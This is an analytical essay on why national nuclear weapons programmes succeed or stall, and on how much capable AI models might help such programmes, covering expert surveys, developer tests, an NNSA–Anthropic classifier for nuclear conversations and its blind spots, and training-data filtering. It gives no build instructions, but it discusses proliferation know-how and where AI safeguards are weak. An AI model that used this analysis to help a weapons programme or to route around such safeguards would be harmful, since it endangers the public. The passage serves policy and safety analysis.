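Hymans's own explanation is management. He argues that scientists and engineers work well when their government gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment, usually through national pride. Leaders who threaten them, set impossible deadlines or promote loyal incompetents undermine the professional standards the project depends on. Leaders can do this more freely in neo-patrimonial states, where they run the government much like personal property, than in what Hymans calls Weberian legal-rational states (after the sociologist Max Weber), where rules and offices restrain them.

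He contrasts Iraq with China. He argues that Saddam Hussein always kept his scientists under threat, but that political control became suffocating only when Hussein Kamel took over the programme in 1987. China was also a dictatorship, but General Nie Rongzhen, who ran its weapons work, was good at protecting his scientists from politics. China's bomb programme also did better when the faction around President Liu Shaoqi, which favoured orderly administration, was stronger than Mao's.

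The reviewers in a roundtable on the book, McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), agreed that management mattered but disagreed about how much Hymans had explained. Matthew Fuhrmann, who studies nuclear assistance, pointed out that the Soviet Union was a neo-patrimonial state and still built the bomb faster than anyone except the United States. Hymans attributed this to Soviet leaders' respect for the programme's autonomy. According to a story in the New York Review of Books, Beria once complained to Stalin about the scientists' politics, and Stalin replied, "You leave my physicists alone. We can shoot them later." The story may not be true, but it shows why this is hard to call respect, since Soviet physicists had some control over their work but also feared for their lives.

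Fuhrmann also thought Hymans had dismissed other explanations too quickly. The Americans built a bomb fast partly because they were fighting the largest war in history, and Brazil may have lost interest partly because it felt safer. The case studies persuaded him that management matters, but did not show him how much it matters compared with other factors.

Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell, raised a more damaging objection about Iraq. On Hymans's own evidence, Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani put much of the blame on Jafar, the physicist in charge, for running his staff autocratically and restricting contact between them. He added that the same Iraqi government produced ballistic missiles and chemical weapons, and that Mao's government interfered in China's bomb project more than Saddam did in Iraq's.

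Kampani suggested a different problem, that political leaders can't judge technical work. Governments usually have other experts check such work, but secrecy keeps those experts out of a weapons programme. This fits Iraq well, where Kamel's subordinates gave him reports he couldn't understand, and a single batch of enriched uranium may have quietened Jafar's critics. On this view, freedom alone would not have been enough for the scientists, who also needed more supervision of the right kind.

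Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, and that exceptional people such as Nie or Kamel can offset or worsen them. He also said states lie on a spectrum between his two types. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can attribute almost any exception to a capable or brutal individual.

### A rough test

The roundtable contains enough information for a crude check. Hymans used an index of government capacity as a rough stand-in for his two types of state, and Fuhrmann listed the ten projects in countries that scored low on it. Combining the list with Hymans's results, and leaving out Iran, gives this:

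| Start of project | Low-scoring states | Higher-scoring states |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 2 of 2 succeeded | 5 of 5 succeeded |
| 1970 or later | 2 of 7 succeeded | 1 of 2 succeeded |

Overall, six of the seven higher-scoring states got a bomb, compared with four of the nine low-scoring ones. Within each period, though, the index explains very little. Every early project succeeded, whatever the state's score, and the later period has only two higher-scoring states, South Africa, which succeeded, and South Korea, which did not. Something else that changed around 1970, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the pressure that came with it, could therefore explain part of the decline in the success rate.

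The index is a better guide to speed. The low-scoring states that succeeded took 9, 10, 18 and 29 years, an average of 16.5, while the higher-scoring ones averaged 6.5. Hymans would expect this, but he calls the index "really very crude" and puts little weight on it. For instance, it rates India about the same as Yugoslavia, although he thinks India had strong institutions in the 1960s and 1970s.

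### State capacity in Iraq and Libya

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares Iraq and Libya in much more detail. It attributes both failures to weak state capacity, meaning a government's limited ability to plan, staff, run and review complex projects. This explanation is broader than Hymans's, because a government can lack capacity without interfering.

Libya lacked basic technical skill. The New York Review of Books reports that IAEA instructors sent to teach nuclear physics and engineering there gave up because nobody came to the lectures. The review concludes that Libya never had the remotest chance of making nuclear weapons on its own. That goes a little further than the evidence, since Libya could in principle have trained people abroad, as other countries did. But a state that can't get people to attend courses at home would probably struggle to train them abroad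 too.

Iraq had the scientists, but the government's relationship with them held the programme back. Hussein Shahristani, a leading figure in the programme, was arrested and tortured for supposedly straying from the ruling party's doctrine. When Jafar tried to defend him, the government put Jafar under house arrest and had him continue directing parts of the programme from there. The scientists were never quite sure what the government wanted from them, and when a secretary mistakenly typed "Unclear Physics" at the top of a letter, they adopted it as a motto.

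This account is consistent with both Hymans and Kampani. The regime terrorised its scientists and failed to direct them, and the lack of direction may have caused more delay in the early 1980s. The reviewer also raises the possibility that Saddam wanted a bomb only some of the time, which would explain part of the delay.

Information may still matter. Hymans's argument is about what happens to a project with given information, and he did not measure what papers each country had. His trend does show that information is not enough, because later projects could read far more than earlier ones and did worse. But later projects were also mostly in poorer and less well-run states, so the extra information may still have helped them. A badly managed programme with good papers might be faster than a badly managed one without them. Testing this would require comparing programmes by the help they received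 as well as by how well they were run.

### Does foreign help work?

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, recorded for every country and every year from 1945 to 2000 whether it had ever received "sensitive" nuclear assistance from another state. By this he meant help with designing or building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could make it. Twelve countries had received such help, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, were among the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period.

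Kroenig used a Cox proportional-hazards model, a standard method for studying how soon events happen. It estimates a state's risk of acquiring the bomb at a given time *t* as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*βx* + other factors),

where *h*₀ is a baseline risk, *x* is 1 for a state that has had sensitive help and 0 for one that hasn't, and *β* measures the effect of the help. The other factors include wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. He found *β* = 2.093, and since exp(2.093) is about 8.1, help raised the risk by 711 per cent. Among the eighteen states that had a weapons programme, *β* was 1.478 and the increase was 338 per cent. The second figure is more useful here, because it leaves out the many countries that never wanted a bomb.

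Both figures are uncertain. Kroenig's standard errors imply that help could have multiplied the risk among states with a programme by anything from 1.1 to 17. In a footnote, he reports that the effect stops being statistically significant if any two of China, Israel and Pakistan are left out. His result therefore depends largely on three countries, although the data set has 5,901 observations. In the same model, having an industrial base (making steel and generating a good deal of electricity) raised the risk by almost 3,000 per cent, about four times as much as foreign help did.

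Kroenig's variable also makes it hard to judge the effect of documents alone. According to his table, only Israel, Pakistan and Libya certainly received a weapon design. Israel and Pakistan got the bomb, but they also received other help. France built Israel a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, trained its scientists and let Israelis watch French tests, and China supplied Pakistan with uranium and technicians. Kroenig himself thinks such help is valuable partly because tacit knowledge comes with it.

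Kroenig's data leave out most of the documents in this history because he counts only help that states gave. The Soviet Union therefore counts as unassisted despite Klaus Fuchs's spying, as does Britain despite its Los Alamos veterans. Iraq is on the list because of a plutonium plant from Italy, not the centrifuge drawings that Stemmler carried to Baghdad. The 711 per cent figure therefore does not measure the effect of stolen blueprints.

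### When help gets in the way

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, has argued since 2005 that recipients of nuclear assistance will still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. In a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, he also argued that help can slow a programme down. Hymans says in the roundtable that the chapter's statistical tests across many countries support his own view that a well-managed project gains a great deal from foreign help, while a badly managed one gains far less and may end up worse off.

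Yugoslavia is the main example of how this could happen. It received a lot of civilian nuclear help under Atoms for Peace, which gave its best scientists the contacts and qualifications they needed to move to the West. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the people who might have built it had left. In Argentina, Juan Perón's government trusted a foreign scientist and fell for one of the great scientific frauds of the century.

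Fuhrmann was not persuaded, because his own research had found that peaceful nuclear assistance encourages proliferation and he could think of no case besides Yugoslavia that clearly followed the pattern. India gained from civilian help, and he thought Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would have had better chances if they had used such help to train more people. Hymans replied that his claim was weaker than the one Fuhrmann was attacking.

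Kroenig reports in a footnote to his article that countries that had ever received help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. That fits the idea that civilian help can drain a programme of talent, but Kroenig prefers another explanation, that countries had accepted reactors in exchange for giving up weapons. Either could be true, and the footnote doesn't distinguish them.

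Kroenig's and Montgomery's findings could both be right, because foreign help could raise the average recipient's odds of building a bomb and still do nothing for a badly run programme, or even harm it. By 2000 Pakistan had used foreign help to build weapons, while Libya was only beginning to unpack its centrifuges. However, Kroenig's average also includes countries such as Japan, which received help with a plutonium plant and has never built a bomb. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of management from the effect of wanting a bomb.

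### Centrifuges without help

Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign assistance or restricted parts. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had managed it with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", at a level that many developing countries could now match.

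Kemp's explanation is that countries have advanced while bomb technology has stayed the same. The necessary manufacturing tools were the best in the world in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1980s. Dennis described the same process with the DNA-copying machine. If Kemp is right, tacit knowledge was a much higher barrier for Khariton's laboratory than it is for a competent engineering team today.

The cases in this history only partly fit Kemp's argument. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and Iraq all had foreign centrifuge technology. They might have managed alone with more time, but they didn't try for long. Kemp's evidence also comes from how countries developed centrifuges, which is a smaller task than running thousands of them together for years, and smaller still than making a bomb.

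Kemp's countries were also a different group from Hymans's. He noted in an MIT News *3 Questions* interview that most countries that had mastered the centrifuge, such as Italy and Sweden, never went on to build weapons. Hymans counted only countries that had decided to build a bomb, and since 1970 most of those have been poorer or more isolated. If the states best able to make a bomb mostly choose not to, the ability to make one can spread while the success rate of those who try falls. Michael Chase, of the US Naval War College, likewise concluded from Hymans's work that the countries most likely to succeed quickly would be well-run American allies such as Japan and South Korea.

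Kemp and Hymans also agree that poor management can hold back a weapons programme, but they disagree about how many states are badly run. Kemp told MIT News that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been held back by their own institutions. He thinks such barriers will stop only a small number of future states. Hymans would expect them to stop more, because he thinks weak institutions are common among the countries that want the bomb.

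### Iran's broken centrifuges

Iran's first centrifuges kept breaking. Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, who headed its atomic energy organisation, later explained that technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces that unbalanced the fast-spinning parts. The staff began wearing gloves once they found the cause.

The story is a good test of how missing skill affects a programme, because Iran had drawings and parts from the Khan network and still didn't know this. Nobody had to come from Pakistan to teach the Iranians, who found out by breaking machines, as Dennis, and MacKenzie and Spinardi, would expect of a team without a teacher. A sentence in a better manual would have spared them the failures, so the story is evidence for the value of complete documents as much as of experience.

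The time Iran lost is harder to estimate. The network began supplying Iran in 1987, but Iran did not begin enriching uranium until 2006, while Khan's laboratory in Pakistan had taken two years. Dirty hands can't explain much of that gap. Iran was at war with Iraq until 1988, had to buy its parts in secret and, according to Hymans, suffered from the same kind of political interference as other neo-patrimonial states. But it did learn, and it went on to run thousands of centrifuges.

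Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a "show stopper". He thinks a country will be difficult to stop if it has the resources, the time and a civilian nuclear power programme, and makes the bomb a priority, as North Korea did. He thinks the main benefit of making skills hard for such a country to acquire is that diplomacy and sanctions get longer to work.

A delay can also turn into a failure, if something else ends the programme in the meantime. Suppose that each year a programme runs a 5 per cent risk of ending because of war, sanctions, a change of government or an agreement. The chance that it lasts long enough to finish is

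0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 for a seven-year programme, and 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42 for a seventeen-year one.

The 5 per cent is invented, and the two durations are Hymans's averages. On these numbers, slowing programmes from seven years to seventeen would stop more than a third of those that would otherwise have finished, though the bomb would remain possible for all of them. The clearest real example is Iraq, where the war stopped the centrifuge work in 1991.

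## A capable AI model compared with a leaked set of documents

The governments in this history got foreign nuclear knowledge from spies, allies, smugglers, hired engineers and libraries. They could now also ask a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text until it can answer questions and work through problems in most technical fields. That text includes a good deal of the public internet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of its new models, confirms this for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the American company released in September. The Smyth Report, declassified American research, inspectors' findings and decades of textbooks are on the internet, so a capable model has probably learned some things that a spy would once have had to steal.

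A model's value to a bomb programme depends on how much ability it adds beyond what other sources already give. People who study AI risk call this uplift. Livermore's three beginners designed a credible bomb from published sources in the 1960s, and there is far more to read today, so uplift should be measured against what a few able physicists could do with a good library.

### What a model adds to each use of a document

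Nobody needs a model to learn that an atomic bomb is possible. Hiroshima proved that, and nine states now have nuclear weapons.

A model can help a programme narrow the routes to a bomb, but a programme can already do much of this with public writing. In 1981, Iraqi scientists used the open literature to compare enrichment methods and made a defensible choice within months. A model could have given them a similar comparison in an afternoon and fitted it to Iraq's own industry. That would have saved little time compared with the nine years that followed, in which Iraq never got its machines to work reliably.

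If Kampani is right that political leaders can't judge secret technical work, a capable model might help them more than it helps the scientists. An Iraqi official could have asked one to explain the designers' reports and point out how much harder a lighter bomb would be to build. This is speculation, and it assumes the reports were honest. If a laboratory presents one good batch of uranium as a sign of steady progress, a model that has only the laboratory's report may be as easy to mislead as the official.

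A model trained on public text is a worse source of designs to copy than a spy. Bajema and Zarka (2025) write in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of how AI affects the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that the science behind nuclear weapons is well documented in the open literature but the critical design details are highly classified. A model could still propose its own design. But the drawings that Fuchs and the Khan network passed on were valuable because those bombs had already exploded, and Khariton and Kurchatov chose the American design over a Soviet one for that reason. A model's design would be more like the one from the Nth Country Experiment, which would probably have worked but whose yield nobody could predict with confidence.

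The boundary between public and secret knowledge isn't sharp, though, because somebody can combine public facts into something secret. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which Howard Morland had written from interviews and public sources. The government accepted that the science was public, but argued that setting out certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous, and a judge granted a preliminary order against publication. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers on AI and law, argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a court could treat a model's answers in the same way. Morland had to find the pieces and see how they fitted together, and a model might do some of that for a reader who couldn't.

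A model differs most from a set of stolen papers when scientists use it to check their own results. The public record contains far fewer measurements than a weapons laboratory does, and theory alone can't replace them. When Kurchatov's estimates agreed with the spies' figures, the agreement was evidence that they were right, because two groups had done the work separately. If a model's figure agrees with a textbook, the model may only be repeating the textbook. But a model can check a scientist's arithmetic and reasoning, which a stack of reports can't do.

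### Where the comparison fails

Stolen papers have usually had few readers. Only a handful of Soviet scientists saw what Fuchs supplied, and the United States could lock Libya's bomb drawings in a vault. In 2006 the American government could still close the website with the Iraqi documents, although it couldn't recover copies people had already made. An AI model can serve millions of people at once, and anyone who has its files can copy them as often as they like.

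The danger from copying depends on how the developer releases the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Zhang and Henderson point out that if secret weapon data can be retrieved from published weights, nobody can take the release back. Other developers keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can change the model, turn customers away and look for signs of misuse. That gives them more control than a government has over a leaked document, because the government cannot tell from the document who is reading it.

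A public model also needs no spy or seller, which removes several of the delays in this history. Soviet intelligence kept its nuclear papers from the physicists for most of a year, and officials later refused to show Tamm's group Fuchs's hydrogen bomb papers. With no spy to protect, a programme could let all its engineers use a public model, much as Kurchatov could discuss the Smyth Report with anyone. Khariton's staff suspected a trick in the American sketches, and Iraq suspected one in Khan's offer, but a government would have less reason to suspect a public model. However, a government that used a foreign company's model in secret weapons work would have to worry about who could read its questions.

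Unlike a document, a capable AI model can respond to a confused reader. It can explain an unfamiliar term, go over a point again and suggest what the reader may have overlooked. The scientists Collins studied did not know that the length of a wire mattered, and Libya's scientists did not know that their weapon papers had parts missing. Such help would also have been useful to the Chinese scientists who called their Soviet lecturers "mute monks". But a model can only provide what somebody has written down or what it can work out from that.

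A model that works through problems also does part of a hired specialist's job. Livermore's designers had laboratory staff to do calculations for them, and Stemmler spent hours explaining his drawings to the Iraqis. A model could do some of the calculating and explaining, but it couldn't hear a fault in a vacuum system from outside the building, as Stemmler did.

The last difference is that a document's mistakes stay the same each time someone reads it, while a model may make new ones in every conversation. Both can be wrong without giving any sign of it, as Fuchs's hydrogen bomb papers showed for documents, but a document's readers can compare notes and eventually find its mistakes. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on biological and chemical weapons for Anthropic found answers that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that "proved to be guesses". The model's first plans were too optimistic,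 and it played down practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans.

Those tests used a version without the usual safeguards, and none of them concerned nuclear weapons, but the pattern still matches the history. Kurchatov got more from stolen papers than Libya did because he had a laboratory that could test them. A model makes a document easier to understand, but it doesn't supply the laboratory or the nuclear tests that Livermore used to correct its computer programs.

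### What experts expected in 2025

Bajema and Zarka spent a year on their study, which an agency of the US Defense Department funded and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published in September 2025. They interviewed specialists, held a workshop and sent out a survey of about 150 questions. Each of the main questions on nuclear weapons was answered by 20 to 42 people, most of them from the United States and allied countries.

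Most of these respondents thought that AI could help design and simulate weapons if it had good data. They expected more from specialised programs trained on technical measurements than from general models such as ChatGPT. They also thought AI might improve enrichment, but only to a limited extent because the process is complex and data is scarce. Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps those who already have skill and money more than beginners. Many of the experts likewise said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

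According to the study, advanced nuclear states would benefit little because they have already perfected their designs. If beginners also gain little, countries with trained scientists but no bomb should gain the most. Iraq was in this position in the 1980s. Its designers had improved on each of their five designs and might have benefited from a knowledgeable critic. This conclusion is less comforting than the slogan suggests, because most states that have seriously tried to build a bomb were in this middle group when they started.

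The study measured opinions, and experts have a poor record of forecasting in this field. Most expected bombs to become easier to build after 1970, but the success rate fell instead. That mistake gives some support to people who doubt the danger from AI. But one of the respondents' reasons for caution has weakened since they answered. They assumed that AI needs large amounts of relevant data, most of which is secret. A program that finds patterns in measurements does need such data, but a model that can reason from general physics needs less of it. Bajema and Zarka allow that AI might begin to advance science on its own and reduce the need for tacit knowledge if general models came to match or exceed human knowledge in every field.

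Other expert work in 2025 covered different questions. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts but deliberately left out whether AI would help weak groups get a bomb. The Vienna Center also brought AI developers and nuclear security specialists together in two online meetings, in July and October 2025, and consulted others individually. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, funded this work.

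Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, explain that the meetings avoided the details of weapon design, which would have required secret information. The participants discussed whether AI could help criminals steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear site. Their main worry was that a model could collect and combine more public information than a human reader could handle. Some doubted that this was new, because older software can also sift through a lot of data. Since the participants only held discussions and ran no tests, they could identify things worth testing but couldn't show how much a model would help anyone.

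*Research Update* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes getting nuclear material as the main obstacle for a malicious group and dangerous knowledge as a lesser one. It suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better use of effort than concentrating on what AI can do. This conclusion suits AI companies because it gives most of the work to others. It also fits the history, at least for a group that has to steal its material. It is much less relevant to a government that can build its own plants, a case the meetings did not cover.

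### The case for greater worry

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, do consider governments, and they are much more worried. They write that in the worst case the most advanced models "may rival entire weapon design teams" within a few years, mainly by making tacit knowledge easier to acquire. They argue that AI companies don't want to help anyone build a bomb, but make more money from models that are better at mathematics, programming and science. A model with those abilities has some of the skills a weapons programme needs, whether or not its developer intended it.

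Montgomery has extended his older argument to AI and expects many states to struggle to use it, as they struggled with foreign nuclear help. Allison and Herzog reply that earlier programmes had to absorb complicated hardware, whereas AI is on sale everywhere and most states already have people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where the drone-racing community became the core of the army's drone operations. The comparison only partly supports their reply, because drone racers already had the practical skill the army needed, while being good at using AI doesn't teach someone to cast metal or run an enrichment plant.

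To show how the balance might change, Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model of a race between hiding a weapons programme and detecting one. Hiding starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50. AI drives the hiding score up along a smooth curve, while the detection score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. If the hiding score grows fast enough, it overtakes the detection score. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the question, not as a forecast. It can't be evidence that AI models will match design teams, because they assumed the growth in AI's contribution.

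Suppose that they are right about design teams all the same. In Iraq's ordinary programme, without the short cut of using reactor fuel, the material set the pace, so even a model that cut the design work to six months would have saved no time. If a model had instead left the 3.7 years of design work alone and taken one year off the 5.2 years that the material needed, then

time saved = max(5.2, 3.7) − max(4.2, 3.7) = 1.0,

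or a full year. Allison and Herzog do argue that AI could help with the production of fissile material as well as with weapons. For most states this matters more than the claim about design teams, and there is less evidence for it. Much of Iraq's trouble at Tarmiya came from parts that kept breaking and a shortage of trained staff, and advice from a model would have solved only some of that.

People who are less worried often cite the importance of tacit knowledge, but researchers on biological weapons have challenged this argument. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that depend on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They think most of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, and that language models can supply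 those words.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. Some of what the laser builders and Iran's centrifuge technicians lacked could have been explained in a sentence, and tacit knowledge is usually defined to include things that nobody has yet written down. Once someone writes them down, a model can repeat them to anyone. But the argument can't simply be moved from biology to nuclear weapons, because making fissile material takes an industrial plant of a kind that biologists don't need, and no explanation can replace it. Brent and McKelvey's objection is therefore much weaker against an assessment of nuclear risk that depends on fissile material than against one that depends on tacit knowledge alone.

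### What developers have tested

In December 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published tests of its model o1 on nuclear topics. The model did 20 per cent better than an earlier one on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and the spread of nuclear weapons. OpenAI also wrote 87 questions for specialists that it said required "expert and tacit knowledge". Nine people with experience of nuclear and radiological work in government and industry questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

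A multiple-choice test can measure how much a model knows, but it's an odd way to measure tacit knowledge, because someone has already put the right answer into words. The nine specialists could judge whether the model's answers were sound, which is closer to the real question, but they had expertise that a struggling programme would lack. To measure uplift directly, a developer would have to give the same task to similar people, some with a model and some without. The tests are also two years old, and models have improved a great deal since.

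Anthropic's more recent material covers nuclear weapons less. In May 2025 the company's policy on dangerous abilities set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still has a heading for all four. Two of the four priority risks in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, concern chemical and biological weapons, and none concerns nuclear weapons. The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological tests but no nuclear section.

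The company chooses its priorities by asking how likely and how serious the damage would be, whether AI adds something that other technologies don't, what has happened in the past and how much warning there would be. Nuclear weapons would rank low on some of these criteria, since building them takes years and large plants, which gives other governments time to notice. Leaving them off the list is therefore defensible, but it doesn't show that the newest models are of little use to a nuclear programme, and it gives the public less evidence just as the models are getting better. Some testing may continue in secret, since publishing the full results would show which answers were dangerous.

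For now, the best substitute is the newer models' performance in other fields. Anthropic asked experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, another gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4.

In a separate exercise, five PhD biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two teams had a plant disease expert, and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably identify their plans, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants rated the task as impossible without the model.

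The exercise suggests that a trained scientist with a model can do much of the planning that once required a specialist in the exact field. That would have been useful to Iraq, which had plenty of able scientists but few with the right experience. But no team worked without a model, so the only evidence of how much the model added is the participants' opinions. The exercise also ended with a plan, and the Iraqi and British programmes had most of their trouble after the planning stage.

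### A classifier for nuclear conversations

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, began testing in April 2024 whether people could misuse Anthropic's models, for example to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company has described the arrangement but not what the NNSA's experts found.

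In August 2025 Anthropic announced a safeguard that came out of this work, a program called a classifier that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company had already begun using it on a limited share of conversations with Claude. Anthropic's staff built the classifier from a list of warning signs that the NNSA had drawn up from its tests, at a level of secrecy that allowed them to read it.

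The agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its customers' private conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial examples. Anthropic generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous examples, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall.

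These three numbers show what the test was made of. Every mistake was a dangerous example that the classifier missed, so the share of dangerous examples in the test was

(100 − 96.2) ÷ (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73.

If there were slightly more than 300 examples, only 80 or 90 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have more than a 40 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in a test that small.

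This matters because almost everyone who talks to an AI model about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 conversations in every 10,000 are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would then flag about 9 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, so only one flag in twelve would be right. Anthropic did have this kind of trouble when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, sorted them correctly. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know that it was running.

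Anthropic has offered its method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Such a classifier works only on conversations that pass through the developer's own computers, so it offers no protection for a model whose weights anyone can download. The results show that a developer can find most worrying conversations, but they don't measure uplift, meaning how much the people in those conversations could have learned.

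### Removing papers from the training text

Developers can also leave chosen documents out of the text they train a model on, which is called training data filtering. For example, they could leave out the Iraqi files that officials took off the internet in 2006. This could keep a model from learning measured results, records of failed attempts and notes on manufacture, which were valuable to the programmes that had them because they are hard to work out from theory.

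Filtering could not remove general physics, chemistry and engineering without making the model useless to reactor engineers, doctors and nuclear inspectors. Livermore's beginners started with little more than that kind of knowledge. A capable model that kept it could presumably work out some of what the filter had removed, especially the basic principles of a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum says that dangerous knowledge is harder to separate out in nuclear security than in biology or chemistry, and that how well filtering works is an open question.

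The value of removing weapon papers from a model depends partly on what slows a programme most. If fissile material is the last thing the programme obtains, removing the papers protects against very little. Libya had a complete set of centrifuge drawings and most of a bomb design, and it was still years away from a weapon. The papers would also remain public elsewhere, and a crude filter would remove histories and arms control studies too. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later stages. For nuclear weapons, that would mostly mean fissile material, which inspectors already monitor.

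However, the fissile material does not always come last. By A. Q. Khan's account, Pakistan had Chinese uranium for two bombs by 1982 and still needed two or three years to make a device. Iraq's crash programme would have used reactor fuel it already had, and a group that stole its material would also still need a design. Papers on producing fissile material could matter even more than papers on weapons, because production is usually the longest part of a programme. Even a small delay can matter if a war or an agreement ends the programme in the meantime.

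The two arguments mostly concern different papers and different users. The sceptics are right that filtering would do little to restrict general knowledge or to hinder a state that is still struggling to make its first enriched uranium. Filtering seems more worthwhile for a short list of detailed technical papers, and for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, since the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

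That list would be hard to draw up because the people who know which public papers are the most sensitive mostly work for governments and are not free to say. Publishing it would also show everyone else where to look. The NNSA and Anthropic dealt with a similar problem by agreeing on warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see. A list of papers would need the same kind of arrangement before developers began training.
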